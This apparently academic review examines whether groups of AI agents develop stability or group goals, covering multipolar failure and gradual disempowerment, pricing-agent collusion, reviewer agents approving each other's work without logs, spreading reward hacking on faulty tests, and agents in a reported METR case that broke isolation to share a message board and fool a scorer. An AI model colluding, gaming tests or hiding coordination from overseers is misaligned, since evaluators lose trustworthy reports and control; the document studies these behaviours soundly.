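Other writers describe groups of AI systems that could do great harm without having a goal. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) discusses processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, it does not matter who is in front, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

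Critch's main example is a story about companies that automate their work. AI tools take over management before engineering in one version and after it in another. In a third, the banks automate too, whereas in the original, companies abandon banks for digital currencies. In every version, companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer stop them from using up the resources that human life depends on. Critch regards competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the process moving toward this outcome. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular firms' choices do.

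Such a process shows plasticity and recovery, and it can outlast its participants, as Doolittle's song outlasts its singers. But Critch declines to call such processes agents, because this would cause more confusion than it is worth. That seems right, since competition among companies is enough to explain the trend. The trend is only the sum of many separate contests, like the grey squirrels' replacement of the red ones.

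The step from automation to harm is the weaker part of the story. Competition may force companies to produce efficiently, but it does not by itself determine who receives what they produce. If each company's AI faithfully served its owners, the owners could still spend the proceeds on food and clean water. Harm also requires that companies lose out when they stop to consult people or set resources aside for them, and that this pressure is strong enough to prevent any agreement on limits. Critch does not think this outcome is inevitable. He recommends changing the competitive conditions as well as the individual systems, and adds that some self-sustaining processes are good, such as competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

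Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state if these systems no longer depend on human participation. People control them partly through voting and through what they choose to buy, but the systems also serve human interests because they cannot run without people. For instance, a government funded by taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If AI did most of the work, taxes on automated companies could fund the government instead, and that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence gradual disempowerment, and it does not require any AI system to seize power.

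Like the organizational account of functions, this argument is about mutual maintenance. People sustain institutions, which partly sustain them in return. AI could take over people's role in sustaining institutions, which could then maintain themselves just as well without serving people. Similarly, a clear lake that turns green is no less stable afterwards, but it is worse for its plants.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario contains only positive feedback. As AI spreads, people who dislike its effects may organize, strike or elect governments that restrict it, which could slow, divert or reverse the trend. History offers many examples of people shaping the technologies around them, so Jedlička thinks a smooth slide towards disempowerment is unlikely. Those who predict a runaway trend bear a burden of proof similar to the one Kirchner placed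 on Gaia's supporters, who had to show that the stabilizing feedbacks outweigh the others.

The objection makes the scenario less certain but does not refute it, because negative feedback can prevent the scenario only if it is strong enough and acts in time. Automation provokes strikes but also weakens them, since a strike works only if the employer needs the workers. Votes depend less directly on labour, so the outcome depends largely on whether people use them while institutions still have reasons to respond other than needing people's labour.

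### How AI systems differ from organisms

AI ecosystems differ from biological ones mainly in that people copy, update and switch off AI systems. Hammond and colleagues compare the choices of developers, users and regulators with the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Selection among AI systems fits Lewontin's recipe without loosening it, because the systems vary, people keep some and discard others, and copies closely resemble the originals.

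Selection can act on groups of agents just as easily. A company might run ten teams of agents, keep the one that performs best, and copy its files to the other nine. Each new team then has exactly one parent, unlike a pond. Inheritance here depends on people, as it did in the experiments on ecosystems in pots, but copying is normal practice among AI systems. So if a team of agents starts behaving as though it had a goal, the first thing to check is whether somebody designed it to do so or kept it because it did. The worldwide AI ecosystem does not belong to a population of ecosystems that can be selected and copied, so the old objection to Gaia still applies to it.

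Researchers disagree about what human selection of AI implies for safety. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection made organisms selfish because they competed for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful. On this view, AI systems have no reason to seek domination, and the greater danger is that they flatter their users. But people select individual products, which gives little assurance about the combined side effects of many products. Hammond and colleagues also warn that training agents to outperform one another could favour aggression or deception. Any reassurance from human selection also depends on people continuing to control which AI lineages receive computing resources, which *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) says they will do "at least initially".

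AI agents also have much more in common than the organisms in a forest do, because many of them run on a few models with overlapping training data. If 100 agents on one model all write dates in the same format, their training may explain it without any convention having formed among them. Shared training also leaves less variation for selection to act on, though instructions and memory files can still differ, and it makes agents more likely to fail at the same time. If 100 agents each fail on 1 per cent of days because of a flaw in their common model, they will all fail together about once every three months, whereas independent failures at the same rate would practically never all fall on the same day.

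AI ecosystems have short histories. A planet that has stayed habitable for billions of years gives some evidence of stabilizing feedback, but a market of agents that has run smoothly for a year may only have met no serious disturbance. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which people control which types of AI spread until that control ends. The mix of types does not change at once, so behaviour soon afterwards may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

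How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. A type that starts at 1 per cent of the population and has a 5 per cent advantage in each generation needs about 94 generations to reach half. That is more than 23 years if a generation is a new model every three months, but only about three months if it is a daily revision of the agents' instructions. Conventions and memory files could therefore show the effects of selection long before the models do.

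AI ecosystems are much easier to experiment on than the Earth, however. Researchers can run the same agents many times, edit or remove their memories, and replay events to see what changes, but they cannot rerun the Earth's history without plants.

### Stability, goals and conflict

A system can be stable without having a goal, and it can have a goal that suits its members well. The queue, for example, is stable but works badly for its members. Each agent finishes 10 jobs an hour and waits 10 minutes for each. If the operator cleared the queue and every agent then sent exactly 10 jobs an hour, they would finish just as much work with almost no wait. Instead, each agent responds to the empty queue by sending 20 jobs an hour, and within half an hour the wait is nearly back to 10 minutes. This happens because all 100 agents follow the same simple rule, though the operator might mistake it for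 resistance by the group.

The case for ascribing a goal would be stronger if the agents changed their rules whenever the operator tried something new, so that the wait returned to 10 minutes in a different way each time. It would be stronger still if the agents had kept certain rules because those rules had previously brought the wait back to 10 minutes.

A group's goal need not conflict with those of its members. A learning program made up of an actor and a critic pursues a reward that neither part aims at, but the critic still makes accurate predictions and the actor still picks highly rated actions. The goals conflict only when pursuing the group's goal prevents members, or the people they work for, from achieving their own. For example, a group that worked to preserve a useless 10-minute wait would be in conflict with its members.

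The scenarios described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues require only stability and harm, while the emergent goals that Hammond and colleagues discuss require something more. This difference affects what people can do about each problem. The operator of the queue could charge a fee that deters agents as much as a 10-minute wait does. Each agent would then send 10 jobs an hour to an empty queue, without anyone changing the agents. A group that had the goal of keeping the wait at 10 minutes might find a way around the fee.

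## What experiments and incidents with many AI agents show

Researchers have begun to study groups of real AI agents, mostly built on large language models. In several studies, they disturbed the group or one of its members, so the results can be compared with the early steps of the perturbation test.

### A convention and a stubborn minority

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five turns, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Groups built on three of the four models tested settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents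 also reached agreement.

The models' training influenced which letter the group came to favour. When agents built on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, those with no history picked each about half the time. Agents that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. Agents that had played Q and then M, and had also failed both times, went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this added up until the group favoured M. Testing single agents without histories would not have revealed the bias.

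Once everyone used the same letter, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other one. The whole group switched only when there were enough of these agents. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) for one model to 67 per cent for another. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q drifted to M without any such agents.

The committed agents kept up their pressure throughout, so the experiment measured how much pressure a convention can withstand but not whether it recovers afterward. The results can be explained without a group goal. Agents agreed because matching a partner earned points, and the model's tendencies made some letters easier to agree on than others.

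### Prices that return and prices that stay put

Pricing programs come closer to passing the test. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied two competing sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the programs arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and prices then returned to the high level.

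Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers punish price cuts by copying a market mid-run and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. They kept the random draws the same, so any later difference between the two markets came from the cut. The rival lowered its price by 1.3 times the forced cut, and the seller that had cut first lost money. A rival interested only in its current profit would have lowered its price by only 29 to 44 per cent of the cut, so the rest of the response was punishment.

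The two pricing programs recover from a disturbance by responding to each other's behavior. But each was learning to raise its own profit, so we don't need to credit the pair with a goal. Still, according to Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, collusion between Q-learning programs is fragile when a new rival arrives, because each program has adapted to the one it trained with.

Language models can also keep prices high. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents did so when told only to maximize long-run profit, and they mentioned the risk of price wars in their written plans. But when Tran and Yu tested prompted language models as sellers, forced price cuts led to punishment in only one of nine cases, which suggests that such plans are a poor guide to behaviour.

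They also trained a small language model against three kinds of rival, and then paired copies of the trained model with each other:

| Rival during training | Prices when copies are paired | Response to a 10 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near the competitive level | None |
| One that repeats the agent's last price | Near the monopoly level | None |
| One that keeps undercutting | Near the monopoly level in the successful runs | Matches the cut in full |

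Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced sellers that enforced high prices in this way. Still, the last two rows show why a steady price is weak evidence of regulation. Both pairs earned about the same profits, but only one had a response that made price cuts unprofitable.

Lee ran a market with four AI sellers for 200 periods, using inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four Claude sellers together captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, and four Gemini sellers captured 72 per cent. But after the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. Their prices were steady mainly because they had stopped adjusting them.

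The sellers' shared training showed in their opening prices, which were 3.00 for every Gemini seller and 2.50 for every Claude seller. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Like the invented queue with its useless wait, this arrangement was stable but benefited none of its members.

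The way people set up the agents also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could sustain high prices if they set a new price every period after seeing the full price history. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 periods drifted towards competitive prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. That is easier to explain if high prices come from how each agent interprets its situation than if the group is defending them.

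### Replacing a member

Cahyono tested whether an arrangement between agents could survive the loss of one of them. Two agents checked each other's programming work, and a rule allowed them to approve it only after seeing a complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, far more than the agents could send each other, so the rule always required rejection. But approving usually earned the agents a reward for correct verdicts, and pairs began to approve each other's work without the log. Cahyono saved 45 pairs at this point, 15 for each of three models, and restarted each pair under several conditions.

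Even after the rewards stopped and the agents were notified, pairs still approved each other's work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of later episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the arrangement in every pair.

The pairs came closest to recovering when Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy and kept giving the reward. In pairs built on GPT-6-Luna, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached mutual approval, whether or not one agent was experienced. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never approved anything, so mutual approval did not return.

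The arrangement could continue after one member was replaced, but only if the other kept its memory and the newcomer had a reward. Cahyono also repaired the channel so that complete logs fitted, and planted faulty work. The experienced agents approved that work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were not preserving approval for its own sake.

### Two Claudes in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing published in May 2025, describes conversations between copies of Claude. When the copies had no set task, they tended to move towards questions about consciousness, and then to mutual gratitude and spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, an attractor being a state that a system approaches from many starting points. *Primers • Claude 4* reports that 90 to 100 per cent of open-ended conversations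 reached it. Some conversations that began with one model testing the other for bad behaviour also reached it.

Arriving at the same theme from different openings is a form of plasticity. The 90 to 100 per cent figure does not measure recovery. To test that, someone would have to change the subject after the pair had settled on the theme and see whether they returned to it.

Shared training is the simplest explanation, because both speakers were the same model. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish of Anthropic, Jake Eaton described the models as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". If each copy tends to respond to warmth with slightly more warmth, two of them will push each other to an extreme. That would be positive feedback, which doesn't necessarily keep a conversation within any range. Pairing Claude with models from other developers would help show how much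 of the drift depends on shared training.

Similar agents do not always converge. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave each of 25 agents a small square of a shared canvas and no goal. They drew elaborate but largely unrelated pictures. Common patterns appeared only after Auber limited how much the agents could describe, or gave them aims such as predicting what the canvas would look like. Auber calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that coherence in a group can depend on constraints a designer places on its members.

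### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to pass it and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

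Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12 per cent.

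When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This may be because the new problem removed the examples that agents were copying, rather than because the networks had recovered. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to copy. Seventy per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. As with Cahyono's pairs, the behaviour continued mainly when its history was kept.

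Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat both as permission and as a demonstration of how to pass. Either explanation can apply to each agent separately. Training also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheat behaves somewhat like a trait under selection, because agents copy it, and do so more often when it is labeled "accepted". But this is selection among ways of solving a problem, and it doesn't give the network a goal of spreading them.

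### The message board

A case from July 2026 offers better evidence of a shared aim. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to test in isolation. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to get a pass from the automatic scorer anyway. They assigned jobs, left notes for their successors and adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO.

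Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to produce information for what they called the "collective". Individual self-interest does not easily explain this. The sacrifice was often small, however, because recruiting agents looked for others with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal model. A researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their willingness to help. METR did not investigate this.

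The agents also spent much of their effort trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. The check could send them no signals, just as the Holy Grail could send none to the people searching for it. The agents were guided instead by their own account of the situation, which they passed to one another.

On 6 July, OpenAI erased an earlier message board while fixing the system that the agents had been using. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had created two new boards. The agent that started the larger one did not know about the other. *How good are slop vestigators* mentions another board, on an obscure German wiki. Such agents therefore seem to create boards readily, much as seedlings readily appear on bare ground near a forest. This differs from one group recovering, because the erased messages could not guide the agents that came later. Activity on the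 main board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

An important weakness of METR's evidence is that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material. The investigators warned that these AI readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the agents' exchanges created a higher-level entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the message board. Nobody set it up deliberately, its projects and conventions outlasted particular agents, and its members had different roles. Agents treated its demands as reasons to act. One agent that had promised to take a risk wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and agreed to go ahead after another agent reminded it of its commitment. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, meaning that agents together produce an order that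 then constrains them as if from outside.

He does not claim that the Board meets all the usual conditions for a group agent. It had no fixed membership and no single procedure for making decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible. He compares its independence to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them.

The comparison is a good one, but it shows how little the argument establishes about goals, since a queue can make everyone wait without aiming at anything. What the members wrote is good evidence that the Board influenced them. Showing that the Board had an aim of its own would require evidence that it returned to that aim after being diverted, and that the members' separate aims could not explain the return. Many members already had a reason to fool the scorer before they found the Board.

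### Programs that reproduce

Najarro and colleagues describe Tierra and Avida, two systems in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional mutations, compete and evolve. Researchers have used them to study how parasites and arms races arise. In one set of Avida experiments, selection acted on groups of programs, and programs that had been independent became specialized parts of a larger unit.

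An origin-based account could attribute functions to those parts, since they behave as they do partly because of how earlier groups fared. The language-model groups described above have no such history. Developers trained and selected the models, and agents copied one another's behaviour, but nobody bred new groups from the more successful ones. If such a group did defend some state of its own, selection among groups could not explain it.

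### An experiment that would test for a group goal

No study has measured whether a group of AI agents will restore a feature of the group that nobody asked or rewarded its members to maintain, and will find another way to restore it if the usual way is blocked. An experiment could test this by combining Tran and Yu's forced changes with Cahyono's saved histories.

Suppose that 30 agents share a workspace, and that researchers tell each one only to finish its own programming jobs. Agents may ask one another to check their work, but they earn nothing for it. The experiment would then go as follows:

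1. **Choose the quantity.** Run some groups to find out what settles down, such as the share of jobs that agents check for one another. Write down the expected range before running a new set of groups.
2. **Push it both ways.** Save each group once it has settled, and restart several copies. Leave one alone. In the others, make some agents do more or fewer checks for 20 rounds, and then let them choose again.
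3. **Disable the response.** In another copy, show each agent a recording of the group as it was at the end of the push, so that the agents cannot react to one another.
4. **Block the usual route.** If checking recovers because agents send reminders, for example, stop the reminders and repeat the push.
5. **Make recovery costly.** Pay each agent slightly more for every job that it hands in unchecked.
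6. **Change the members.** Repeat the test with models from different developers, and with fresh agents replacing the old ones one at a time.

Suppose agents normally check 60 per cent of jobs, and the push lowers this to 40 per cent. If the share climbs back to 58 per cent, the group has recovered 18 of the 20 points lost, or 90 per cent. If agents that see only the recording climb back to 45 per cent, they have recovered 25 per cent of the loss through their own habits. The remaining 65 percentage points depend on the agents' responses to one another.

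The pattern of results would help to separate the explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recovery is just as good with the recording | Each agent's own habits |
| Only groups built on a single model recover | Shared training |
| Recovery stops when checking becomes costly | Individual goals |
| Mixed groups recover, but only by the usual route | Simple feedback |
| Mixed groups find a new route, even at a cost to their members | Possibly a goal of the group |

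The experiment would need controls. Tran and Yu included agents instructed to punish, to check that their method could detect punishment. Here, some groups should be instructed to keep checking at 60 per cent, and others should consist of simple programs with fixed rules, which ought to fail once the usual route is closed. The researchers should also run the models on their own computers if possible. In Tran and Yu's tests, undisturbed copies gave the same answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls on locally run models, but in only 23 to 45 per cent through OpenAI's interface.

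A final version could add selection. After each test, researchers would pick the groups that recovered best, copy their memory files into new groups and test those. Comparing them with groups copied at random would show how much of any recovery came from selection.
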